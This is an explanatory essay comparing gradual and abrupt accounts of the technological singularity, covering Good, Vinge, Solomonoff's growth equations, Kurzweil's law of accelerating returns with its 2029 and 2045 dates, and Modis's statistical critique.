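# Abrupt or gradual? Kurzweil, Bostrom and the predicted shape of the technological singularity

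## What "abrupt" and "gradual" mean, and how the idea began, 1958–1993

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. People have written about it since the 1950s and still disagree about how it would arrive. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, expects it to arrive along a smooth curve that has been steepening since long before computers existed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks that once machines do the work of improving machines, they could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in years, months or less. People could predict the singularity decades ahead by extending Kurzweil's curve, but they might have very little warning if Bostrom is right.

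"Gradual" and "abrupt" each cover several different claims, and a process can be abrupt in one sense and gradual in another, so the disagreement is less clear-cut than it sounds. The confusion goes back to the earliest writing on the subject.

### From a remark to a runaway

The word "singularity" entered the discussion in one sentence of *John von Neumann*, an obituary by his friend, the mathematician Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. He was paraphrasing, and he gave neither a date for the conversation nor an argument. The sentence does not mention thinking machines.

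The statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) spells out the missing step. If people manage to build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can build one better than any that people could build, and that machine can in turn build a better one.

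Good's argument doesn't establish how fast machines would improve. Suppose the second machine beats the first by 10 points on some scale, the third beats the second by 5, the fourth beats the third by 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better successor and the chain never ends, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. Good's loop could equally well produce a catastrophe in an afternoon. Choosing between these outcomes requires a claim about how much each round adds and how long it takes. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Solomonoff (1985) expressed such a claim in equations, which are discussed below.

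The idea reached a wide public through Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. Vinge himself said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates largely on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, but he expected the change itself to be abrupt. The old rules would cease to apply "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and the event that set this off would probably surprise even the researchers responsible. The post-human era might then be a month or two away, or only a day or two.

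So Vinge held both positions in the later dispute, expecting a smooth trend up to the threshold and a runaway beyond it. He called the runaway "exponential", a loose use of the word, since ordinary exponential growth has no threshold. He also said that if nobody could automate the design of ever more complicated hardware, the performance curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s and the runaway would never start.

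Later writers gave the term more meanings. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg lists nine, including accelerating change, a horizon past which prediction fails, infinite progress, and the point at which growth begins to slow. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) found that every careful account includes acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. But the "discontinuity" lasts a few hours in some of those accounts and decades in others, which suggests that the word does not refer to the same property in all of them.

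### Three questions inside one

Researchers call the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far above human level the *takeoff*. Bostrom's categories of slow, moderate and fast takeoff describe how long it lasts.

Whether the passage breaks from the earlier trend is a separate question. A *discontinuity* is a jump far above that trend. Even a very steep rise is not a discontinuity if extending the trend would have predicted it.

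A separate, purely mathematical question is whether the formula for growth reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a *finite-time singularity*. Chalmers describes the sense of "singularity" in which speed and intelligence go to infinity as very strict. He uses the word for Good's loop, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

The answers can differ widely, as in a case that Sandberg calls a linear takeover and credits to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Human ability stays fixed while machine ability rises towards it in a straight line from far below. Suppose, for illustration, that machines start at zero and gain 10 points a year, and that the range from an ordinary adult to the best living scientist runs from 1,000 to 1,020. For a century the machines remain below the ordinary adult. They then cross the human range in two years, and two years later they are as far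 above the best scientist as that scientist is above the ordinary adult. People living through those four years would surely call the change abrupt. Yet the machines gained 10 points in each of those years, as in every year before, so the trend had no break, and a straight line never reaches infinity.

This takeover is quick because the human range is narrow compared with the distance already travelled. Whether it is that narrow is an empirical question that no growth formula settles. Sandberg finds the same pattern in an economic model by Robin Hanson, in which computers get steadily cheaper until AI undercuts human labour. The switch from a human-dominated to a machine-dominated economy then takes a few years, even though technological progress does not speed up in the model.

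### Four growth curves

Most quantitative arguments since Solomonoff use one of four curves. In the equations below, A is machine ability on some scale, t is time in years, and dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising at a given moment. If A is gaining 3 points a year, dA/dt is 3. Each curve is defined by a rule that gives this speed from the current level of A, which is how the equations represent feedback. The constant k sets the pace.

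*Exponential growth* follows the rule dA/dt = kA, where A is ability. Ability grows twice as fast when it is twice as large, so its percentage growth rate stays constant. With k = 0.1, A grows at a rate of 10% a year and doubles about every seven years.

*Double exponential growth* follows dA/dt = kA log A. The logarithm, log A, is the power to which 10 must be raised to give A, so it is 1 for 10, 2 for 100 and 3 for 1,000. Using a different base, as mathematicians usually do, only changes k. With k = 0.1, the growth rate is 10% a year when A is 10, 20% when A is 100 and 30% when A is 1,000. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, suggests that this rule could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes somewhat more in a larger community, in proportion to log A. Kurzweil came to favour this kind of growth, which keeps accelerating while A stays finite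 at every date.

*Hyperbolic growth* follows dA/dt = kA^r, where A is ability and r is greater than 1. If r is 2, doubling ability makes it grow four times as fast. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, and the formula gives infinite ability at a finite date.

*Logistic growth*, the S-curve, follows dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), where K is a ceiling on A. While A is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the curve is almost exponential. As A nears K, that term shrinks towards zero and growth slows to a stop.

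All four curves in the table start at A = 10 and initially grow at 10% a year (slightly less for the logistic). The hyperbola has r = 2 and k = 0.01, the other three have k = 0.1, and the logistic ceiling is 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 16.5 | 17.5 | 20 | 16.4 |
| 9 | 24.6 | 30.1 | 100 | 24.2 |
| 9.9 | 26.9 | 34.4 | 1,000 | 26.5 |
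| 10 | 27.2 | 35.0 | infinite | 26.7 |
| 20 | 73.9 | 242 | – | 69.5 |
| 40 | 546 | 480,000 | – | 355 |
| 60 | 4,034 | about 35 trillion | – | 803 |

After five years, three of the curves lie within about one point of each other. With noisy measurements nobody could tell them apart, though one is heading for 35 trillion and another will never pass 1,000. The logistic curve shows almost no sign of its ceiling in the first decade, and it keeps speeding up until year 46. Whether its rise seems abrupt depends on the timescale. The climb from a tenth of the ceiling to nine tenths takes 44 years, which is most of a career but looks like a vertical line on a chart of the last ten thousand years.

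The divergence in the hyperbolic column looks so abrupt because r is set to 2. With the same start and r = 1.1, the date of infinity moves from year 10 to year 100, and with r = 1.001 it moves to year 10,000. By year 20, the r = 1.1 curve has reached only 93, while the double exponential, which never diverges, is at 242. The double exponential stays ahead for almost the whole century, until the diverging curve overtakes it about eighty seconds before the end. Growth with a finite-time singularity can therefore be slow for a long time, even slower than growth without one.

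### Solomonoff's loop

The standard example of hyperbolic growth in AI is a simplified version of the argument Solomonoff made in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years because human engineers put in two years of work. Now hand the work to AI researchers who think as fast as the humans did, and who run on the computers they are improving. Their first doubling takes two years. After it they think twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' worth of work in one year. The doubling after that takes half a year, and the next a quarter. The total time is

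2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 4 years.

The sum never passes 4, however many terms one adds. Each term stands for another doubling, so speed passes every finite level before the four years are up. In the notation above, this is dA/dt = A²/4 with A starting at 1, a hyperbola with r = 2. The sum stays finite only if the doubling times shorten fast enough, a condition that models from 2025 and 2026 give in general form.

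Solomonoff's own equations keep the human computer scientists in the model and include spending on AI. The size of the research community, humans plus AI, grows with the amount spent on AI each year multiplied by the computing power a dollar buys. That computing power doubles every four years when the community has its original size, and proportionally faster as the community grows. The equations reach infinity in a finite time at any positive level of spending, but higher spending brings the date much closer. If one year's budget would buy, at the starting price, AI equivalent to the entire human community, they reach infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.

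Solomonoff guessed that hardware to match one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, which he used to represent the world's computer scientists, would therefore have cost $100 billion. Forty years of steady improvement would cut that to $100 million, and spending $10 million a year from then on would put the infinity point 11 years further away. These estimates assumed that someone had first found a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take one to fifty years.

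The arithmetic in the two-year version is correct, but three of its assumptions are problematic. First, it assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of thinking as the last, whereas Ord points out that Moore's law, the long-running regular doubling of computing power, has needed more and more researchers and capital to keep going. Second, it assumes that only thinking takes time. By the twentieth doubling, the AI researchers would have two minutes to design a new generation of chips, manufacture them and move themselves onto them. Third, it assumes that the doublings can continue forever, which physics rules out.

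Chalmers accepts the physical limits but doubts that they offer much comfort, since human brains are probably nowhere near them. He also notes that the example involves only speed. A *speed explosion* gives the same minds more time to think without necessarily making them more intelligent, although both could happen together if, for example, each generation were twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Vinge had raised the same worry in 1993, when he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight.

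### What the infinity means

Hardly anyone who uses these formulas expects an infinite quantity of anything. Solomonoff remarked that infinities in science usually show where the equations stop being valid, and conceded that "infinity is a bit high". He predicted growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. On Ord's similar reading, something the formula leaves out will take over before the critical date, but by then the formula may have fitted an enormous range of capability better than an exponential would have. The finite-time singularity is a property of the formula, and its date sets an upper limit on how long the formula can hold.

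Whether a trend is exponential also depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved in roughly a straight line on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, and Ord notes that the same progress is exponential on that measure. Divergence depends less on the scale, because if A passes every finite level by some date, so does log A. But it can still disappear on a scale with a maximum. On the day a system stops making mistakes, the average time between them goes to infinity, while its accuracy only reaches 100%.

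World population shows the risk of extrapolating from a fitted curve. Several authors fitted its history to a hyperbola, population = C/(T − t), where C is a constant and T is the year in which the formula reaches infinity. Sandberg reports that they claimed a good fit to the historical data. Population has not followed the curve since 1970.

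## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, 1999–2005

Kurzweil's forecast also extends a fitted curve, so he needed a reason to think that his curve would hold where the population curve had failed. His interest in such curves was practical at first. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, recalls concluding in the 1970s that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, so he began modelling trends to predict what computers could do by the time a product reached the market. By 1999, when he published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he had turned these models into a general theory, the law of accelerating returns.

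### Why one S-curve should follow another

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) starts from a feedback loop in which engineers use the best tools of one generation to make the next, so progress speeds up. Today's computers, for example, run the software engineers use to design tomorrow's. In a second loop, people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Kurzweil also sees the first loop in biology, where the appearance of DNA made later evolution faster, and he regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution.

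No single technology can keep this up. Kurzweil uses the word *paradigm* for a particular way of solving a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip. Each paradigm follows an S-curve, and when it levels off another takes over. By his count, computing was on its fifth paradigm in 2001, integrated circuits, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to come next. The line along the tops of the successive S-curves, known as the envelope, keeps rising.

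The law depends on how high each new paradigm's ceiling is and how soon the paradigm arrives, because a series of S-curves does not automatically produce an exponential. Suppose each paradigm lasts 20 years and has a ceiling 100 times higher than the one before. The envelope then grows by about 26% a year and doubles every three years. If each ceiling were instead a fixed amount above the last, the envelope would be a straight line. If each paradigm still multiplied the ceiling by 100 but the intervals between them kept shrinking, growth would be faster than exponential.

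Kurzweil pointed to four successful handovers from one computing technology to the next and argued that more would come. Sceptics often object that exponential growth stops when resources run out, as it does for rabbits in a new habitat. He answered that technology draws on two practically unlimited resources, the growing stock of tools and the "chaos" of the environment. He used "chaos" in its everyday sense, not the mathematical one, to mean the variety that mutations supply in biology and that inventors and changing markets supply in technology. He thought it remarkable that such disorderly processes produced such smooth trends. Four handovers in one industry are weak evidence for a law of nature, but they do show that computing was improving exponentially long before the integrated circuit.

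### Computing per dollar, and a chart of milestones

The main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. For each machine, Kurzweil plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, after adjusting for inflation. He used a logarithmic scale, on which exponential growth appears as a straight line, and found that the points curved upwards. Computing per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. He fitted this formula to the data, where Y is the year:

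calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11)

The table shows what the formula gives, including its projections beyond 2001.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 8 months |

Computing per dollar rises by more than 14 powers of ten over the twentieth century, while its percentage growth rate rises only 3.4-fold, so it would be easy to mistake a few decades of this curve for an ordinary exponential.

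Kurzweil's other chart covers a much longer period. It plots how long ago each milestone happened, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, against the time until the next. On logarithmic axes, the points lie close to a straight line. Two billion years separate the origin of life from cells with a nucleus, and 14 years the personal computer from the web. Each gap is about half the time from the earlier event to the present. To show that the pattern did not depend on his own choice of events, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The same trend appeared, with more scatter, and it appeared again when the physicist Theodore Modis merged the lists into 28 clusters of events.

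Critics dispute what this chart shows. Its shape also differs from that of the computing data. If every gap were exactly half of the remaining time, the milestones would become infinitely frequent as they approached the present, a hyperbolic pattern. Kurzweil describes the chart as exponential growth in order and complexity, but his equations concern computing.

He also estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, much more slowly than computing per dollar, which doubles yearly. He expected the twenty-first century to bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. Doubling every ten years would give about 15,000, but he also expected the doubling time to shrink.

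### Knowledge, speed and money

Kurzweil's model has two main quantities. W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V is computing speed per dollar. He assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to speed, because people with faster computers learn faster:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, where c₁ and c₂ are constants of proportionality. W therefore grows exponentially with a fixed doubling time, which matches a steady Moore's law but not the shortening doubling times in Kurzweil's data.

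To get those, he adds N, the amount the world spends on computation, and assumes that it grows exponentially at a rate c₄, so that N = c₃e^(c₄t), where e is about 2.718. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to the speed of each machine multiplied by the spending on machines:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) × W

The term in front of W is its percentage growth rate, and that term is now itself growing exponentially. If W starts at W₀, the solution is

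W = W₀ × e^[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)],

an exponential with another exponential in its exponent. The 2001 essay contains an algebra slip here. Its printed solution has an exponent proportional to t², which would make the growth rate rise in a straight line. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book, has the double exponential.

The derivation takes the exponential growth in spending as given, so the second exponential is an assumption of the model. The size of the effect doesn't match the data either. In the model, the growth rate of computing is proportional to spending. Since the fitted growth rate rose 3.4-fold in a century, spending should have risen by the same factor, or about 1.2% a year. But Kurzweil describes an industry that grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to annual revenue of more than a trillion dollars. Extra spending evidently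 produced far less extra progress than the equation predicts. The model gives a curve of the right general shape, but it can't explain why the acceleration was so mild.

### How close the curve comes to infinity

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought the model too pessimistic for a different reason. In a 1999 email, he pointed out that independent inventions multiply each other's effects. For example, one invention might halve the work a program has to do, another might double the computation done by the same circuits, and a third might fit twice as many circuits into the same space. Together they would make computing eight times as fast. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) therefore modelled computing speed as an exponential function of knowledge, V = e^W. If computers then produce new knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, both quantities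 reach infinity at a finite date. This still happens when the model includes people working at a steady pace alongside the computers.

Moravec soon decided that this was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. But weakening the assumption did not easily remove the infinity. If knowledge raises both the speed of each computer and the number of computers in the same proportion, total computing power is proportional to W², and the equations still diverge. If V is proportional to W, they give ordinary exponential growth. The border between the two outcomes lay somewhere between these cases, where he had expected nothing dramatic.

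Kurzweil published the exchange in a dialogue with Max More, a philosopher and early advocate of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), Kurzweil remarks that such formulas produce an infinity strikingly easily, and that a strikingly small change in the assumptions removes it.

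Moravec returned to the problem in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) and found that if dA/dt is proportional to a power of A even slightly above 1, A still reaches infinity in finite time. Replacing the power with a logarithm, as in dA/dt = A(1 + log A), gives a double exponential instead. Squaring the factor in brackets makes A reach infinity in finite time again.

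Kurzweil chose the finite side of this border. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* he writes that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine when matter and energy appear to be finite, and that the trends so far match a double exponential. He therefore prefers a growth term of the form W log W, which in the notation of the four curves is dA/dt = kA log A. He justifies the logarithm by analogy with networks. When the internet doubles in size, its value to each user rises, but by much less than double. If that value is proportional to log n, where n is the number of users, the value of the whole network is proportional to n log n. Ord later applied the same curve to AI systems that improve AI.

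Finite resources are a reason to expect any of these curves to fail at some point, but they don't favour A log A over a hyperbola before then. Although a double exponential never becomes infinite, it quickly passes every finite limit. In the book's *Epilogue* (2005), Kurzweil puts the computing capacity of the entire universe at about 10^90 calculations per second. By his fitted formula, $1,000 would buy that much around the year 2131. He accepts that growth must eventually meet such limits, though not in this century. The better reason to favour A log A is its fit to the data, which extends over a single century.

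### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

Kurzweil predicts that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, conversing so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person. He made a bet on this against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. The date combines forecasts for hardware and software.

To estimate the computing power of one brain, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In 2005 he used 10^16, his estimate for reproducing the functions of all the brain's regions. By his formula, $1,000 would buy either amount around 2023, and he expected supercomputers to reach that level by 2010. On his figures, the hardware would be ready well before 2029.

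The later date depends on software, which Kurzweil expected researchers to obtain by reverse engineering the brain, scanning it in ever finer detail and working out how each region operates. He told More that they had already modelled at least two dozen of its several hundred regions. He also thought the brain's design must be fairly compact, since the human genome, which specifies it, compresses to about 23 million bytes. He therefore judged that the work would be finished by 2029. That estimate concerns the pace of neuroscience, and the formula for computing per dollar is irrelevant to most of it.

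The 2045 date compares machines with the whole of humanity. The research group AI Impacts reconstructed the calculation in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, and it goes as follows:

1. Ten billion brains at 10^16 calculations per second each make 10^26 for the human race.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations per second, and the world spends $10^12 a year on computing. The machines that it buys in one year therefore perform at least 10^26, as much as all human brains together.
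3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26. With the same yearly budget, one year's machines perform 10^35, a billion times the human total.

In the questions and answers that accompany *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil sets the Singularity at 2045, not at the second step, when machines match humans. He predicts that the machine intelligence created in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. His curve continues through that point without a break. If he had chosen a million instead of a billion, his fitted formula would have given a date seven years earlier.

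Giving a single year also makes the figures look more exact than they are. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 in about 13 years would require a doubling every five months, but the formula has doubling times of eight to ten months in that period and reaches 10^26 in 2049.

Kurzweil pointed out that errors in the brain estimate matter little. For example, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* he calculates that simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take 10^19 calculations per second, 1,000 times his main estimate. The table shows when $1,000 would buy various amounts of computing. The first column of dates uses his formula, and the other two start from the same value in 2000 but keep the doubling time constant.

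| Calculations per second | Kurzweil's formula | Doubling every 1.2 years | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (a brain, if he was 1,000 times too high) | 2013 | 2014 | 2024 |
| 10^16 (a brain, main estimate) | 2023 | 2026 | 2044 |
| 10^19 (a brain, detailed simulation) | 2032 | 2038 | 2064 |
| 10^26 (all human brains) | 2049 | 2066 | 2110 |

On his formula, a thousandfold error moves the date for one brain by about nine years, and a lab could make up for it by spending a million dollars instead of a thousand. The growth rate matters much more. If the growth rate of computing per dollar had stopped rising in 2000, the date for all human brains would slip by 17 years, and with a doubling every two years it would slip by about 60. From 2000 onwards, Kurzweil also counts the simpler kind of calculation that neural networks need, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper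 than conventional computing. By his own reckoning, this brings the dates forward by about six years.

### A smooth curve that looks like a break

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil writes that the singularity is mathematically continuous, with "no discontinuity, no rupture". Growth becomes so steep that it looks like a rupture to people who cannot keep up. He had seen something similar on a small scale with the internet. In the 1980s it grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. A decade later it grew at the same rate, from 20 million to 80 million nodes in two years, and seemed to have appeared suddenly.

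In the 2002 dialogue, Max More distinguished several meanings of "singularity". One was a "wall", a point beyond which people can say nothing useful about the future. Another was a "surge", a rapid but continuous change in the human condition. Kurzweil described his own forecast as a surge. He argued that a wall would require change to become literally infinite, whereas someone can always follow what is happening in a surge, even if only a superintelligence.

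Kurzweil expects people to be able to follow these changes because he expects them to merge with their machines. In his 2005 book, he predicts that billions of robots the size of blood cells will travel through the brain's capillaries, communicate with its neurons and add machine intelligence to it. The biological part of a person's intelligence would stay fixed while the added part at least doubled every year. If the added part began at 1% of the biological part and doubled yearly, the two would be equal after about seven years. After twenty years, the machine part would be some 10,000 times larger than the biological part, though it would only have doubled in any one year.

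The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that this person would still be there at the end. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), she warns that after too many changes the one who remains may be somebody else, and that people who enhance themselves may end their lives without knowing it. She challenges the idea that anybody would experience the curve as continuous, not the curve itself. Kurzweil's account also depends on the brain technology arriving in time. If machines pass human intelligence while people remain as they are, all of humanity will see a rupture, even if the curve is smooth.

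Kurzweil's account includes Good's loop of machines designing better machines. He expects machines to redesign themselves in ever shorter cycles, and he says the law predicts this. Unaided human minds could not keep accelerating forever, so machines have to take over the designing for the trend to continue. Vinge, by contrast, saw this handover as the moment when the old rules stopped applying. The disagreement is hard to settle with Kurzweil's data, because people designed all 49 machines on his chart. His equations also don't represent the handover, whereas Moravec's 1999 equations, which reach infinity, have one term for people and another for computers.

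Even on Kurzweil's dates the change is quick. The passage from a machine that converses like a person to the Singularity takes 16 years.

More agreed with much of this but thought that slow parts of society would hold back the fast ones. Electricity and the telephone had taken decades to have widespread effects, and in his consulting work he had watched companies buy powerful software and then fail to reorganise around it. He guessed that the transition would come around the middle of the century, and almost certainly not before 2020. Kurzweil replied that such obstacles are like stones in a stream, which the water flows around. He argued that two world wars and the Great Depression had barely affected the trends, and that people were adopting each new technology faster than the last.

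More suggested that Kurzweil's equations might overstate progress early on, while institutions lag behind the technology, and understate it towards the end, when practice catches up. Such delays would make the transition later and more abrupt.

### What has changed since 2024

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), according to the publisher's summary, Kurzweil predicts that AI will pass human intelligence by the end of the 2020s, become superintelligent during the 2030s, and connect directly to human brains by 2045. He still stood by 2029 and 2045 in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* on itmania.hu. Few forecasters have left a date unchanged for so long. By late 2026, researchers much more skeptical of smooth curves were also predicting human-level AI within a few years, so his 2029 date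 no longer sounds extreme.

Kurzweil's measure of the singularity in 2045 has changed, however. In 2005 it was that the machine intelligence created in one year would be a billion times greater than all human intelligence. In his 2024 book it is a millionfold increase in people's own intelligence, with virtual neurons in the cloud providing the extra capacity. Both could come true, since most machine intelligence might never connect to anybody's brain. But the newer measure makes the date depend more on people merging with machines, and so on progress in brain interfaces as well as computing. He still proposes using tiny robots in the capillaries to make the connection. In November 2026 Fortune described him as an adviser to Subsense, a brain-computer interface company, and quoted him as saying that building thinking machines is "a way of us expanding who we are".

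His medical forecasts have been less stable. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he claimed in 2009 that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty, which does not seem to have happened. In 2024 he said that by 2029 diligent people would reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds a year of life for every year that passes. Two years later, Gefen (2026) reports in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, he put it at around 2032. Kurzweil argues that drug discovery will speed up as computers take over work laboratories now do by hand. But most of the treatments he is counting on are still in cell studies, animal trials or early tests on people, and trials of whether a drug slows ageing must run long enough for patients to age.

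## Does history show an exponential? Kurzweil's critics, 2002–2012

Theodore Modis, who runs a forecasting business, was the most persistent critic of Kurzweil's milestone chart. He had collected the chart's data, which were lists of events, for a study of his own, and he thought they showed that change was about to slow down.

### From dates to a curve

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) examined how complexity had grown since the Big Bang. Complexity has no agreed measure, so he worked from the dates of turning points. He gathered thirteen lists of them. One was his own, and the others came from sources including Carl Sagan, the American Museum of Natural History, a symposium on the history of life and the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. Together the lists contained 302 events, which he grouped into 28 clusters, each with a single date. He dated the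 last cluster, the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, to 1995.

To get from dates to complexity, he defined the importance of a milestone as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all major milestones are equally important, which gives

change at a milestone = constant / years until the next milestone.

Under this rule, a milestone followed by a 50-year gap counts as twice as much change as one followed by a 100-year gap. His measure of complexity therefore contains no information beyond the dates.

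Modis fitted two curves to these values, using each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its calendar year. On the exponential curve, each milestone brings 2.13 times as much change as the one before, so each gap is 47% as long as the previous one. On the other curve, total change follows a logistic, so the change per milestone rises until the midpoint and then falls. The table compares the gaps between his dates with the gaps the two formulas imply.

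| Gap that starts with | His dates (years) | Exponential (years) | Logistic (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cities | 6,100 | 5,700 | 4,200 |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 900 | 590 | 430 |
| Renaissance, printing press | 320 | 280 | 210 |
| Industrial revolution | 120 | 130 | 110 |
| Radio, electricity, cars | 50 | 61 | 62 |
| Nuclear energy, transistor, DNA | 45 | 29 | 42 |
| Internet, human genome | – | 13 | 38 |
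| Next milestone | – | 6 | 45 |
| The one after | – | 3 | 69 |

The exponential does at least as well as the logistic on these gaps until the last completed one, the 45 years from 1950 to 1995. After that, their forecasts differ enormously.

Modis reported a confidence level of 70% for the logistic and 30% for the exponential. Each figure is the chance of getting a fit at least that poor if the curve were right, not the chance that the curve is right, so the data rule out neither. The most recent gaps, which matter most in choosing between the curves, are also the least certain. The other compilers had largely neglected the twentieth century, so Modis relied on his own list, and where a date had only one source he arbitrarily gave it the average error of the other dates. He later called the quality of the fit a weak argument for the logistic. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic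 Growth in Big History* describes the same data as open to either interpretation.

The logistic also has a strange consequence. Because its two halves are symmetrical, Modis concluded that the universe is about halfway through its life.

### Why the curves are so hard to tell apart

Suppose an exponential and a logistic start out together. When the logistic has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p). The difference is 1% at 1% of the ceiling, 11% at 10%, 33% at 25%, and 100% at the midpoint. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, suggests that most people would accept a 15% difference as clear. The curves differ by that much at 13% of the ceiling, when the quantity still has about a sevenfold increase to come.

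Even a twofold difference is easy to miss on a chart that covers many powers of ten. Kurzweil supported his fits with R-squared, a number between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 when a fitted curve accounts for most of the variation in the data. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) objected that a high value proves little, because a steep straight line and an almost flat one are perfectly correlated.

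The earlier example of a logistic curve, which climbs from 10 towards a ceiling of 1,000, shows the problem. An exponential fitted to the logarithms of its values over the first 46 years, up to the midpoint, has an R-squared above 0.99. By then the growth rate has halved, and the quantity will never double again.

Modis preferred a chi-square test, which compares the gaps between the curve and the data with the expected errors. A logistic curve fitted US economic output about three times better on this test than the exponential Kurzweil had used.

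Modis had another explanation for the upward bend in Kurzweil's chart of computing per dollar. The chart plots the ratio of performance to price, and Modis thought each followed its own S-curve. If performance grows at 20% a year while the price at first barely moves and later falls at 20% a year, growth in the ratio rises from 20% to 50% a year, but only because the price has started to fall. Growth slows again once performance nears its ceiling. On this account, the shortening doubling times reflect a transition between two growth rates and are no reason to expect further acceleration.

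It is much easier to show that growth could have a ceiling than to estimate where it is. Modis argued from oil production, Moore's law and world population that growth begins to look explosive at about 7 to 13% of its ceiling, which leaves at most a 14-fold increase. But as he acknowledges, an exponential has no natural point at which it becomes explosive, so the estimate depends on where the observer places that point. His population curves show how far wrong such an estimate can go. A logistic curve fitted to the twentieth century levels off at about 9 billion people, while one fitted to the past two thousand years levels off at 1,750 billion.

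### More milestones in 2025 than in the twentieth century

The exponential that Modis fitted is far more explosive than ordinary exponential growth, because it runs along the sequence of milestones and not along the calendar. If the first gap lasts 13.4 years and each later one is 47% as long as the one before, the gaps add up to

13.4 + 6.3 + 3.0 + 1.4 + … ≈ 25 years.

Infinitely many milestones would fit into a quarter of a century, as in Solomonoff's loop. The curve is a hyperbola when measured in years. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* makes the same point about Kurzweil's milestone chart.

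In 2012 Modis used this to predict that, if the exponential held, 2025 alone would bring more milestones than the entire twentieth century, which has three on his list. His detailed forecast went further, with milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, one every six days by 2022, and infinite change less than a year later. Strictly, then, the formula gives no number for 2025, although Modis allowed that the dates could easily be wrong by more than 20 years.

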